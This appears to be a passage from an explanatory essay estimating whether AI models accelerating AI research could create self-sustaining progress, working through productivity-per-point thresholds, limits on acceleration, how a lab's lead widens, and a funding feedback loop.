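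A one-point gain leads to at least one more only if each point raises research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Claude was no help then and has since made researchers four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the feedback is still below this threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is too high. They expect each point to raise productivity more as models improve, so the feedback could cross the threshold later.

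That conclusion depends on the second step. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. (Effort has probably grown faster in recent years, which would push the threshold back up.) With the 1.5-fold annual improvement at small scale, the threshold would be about 42%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

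The acceleration could also be temporary. If AI can improve only one part of training, progress speeds up at first but stalls once the other parts account for nearly all of the compute. Natural limits have the same effect, since a routine that already runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed. AI could also accelerate only the kinds of research that are easy to check, such as optimising code, and have much less effect on the abilities that matter in the rest of the economy.

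Feedback below the threshold still widens a lead. Suppose a laboratory buys extra compute and moves one point ahead of a rival that can't copy its methods. At 9% per point, the better model helps it gain a little under 0.6 of a point more, which then adds roughly 0.3 more, and so on until the lead levels off at a bit over two points. If researchers are only twice as productive with Claude, the lead levels off at about 1.4 points. It would keep growing by itself only if each point gained led to at least one more.

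Compute is fixed only in the short run, so funding creates another feedback loop. A better model earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pay for more chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual companies, without any visible acceleration in the wider economy. They expect this loop to be slower than feedback through algorithms. But it raises the limit on compute, which more automated labour can't do, and most of the benefit goes to the companies whose models sell best.
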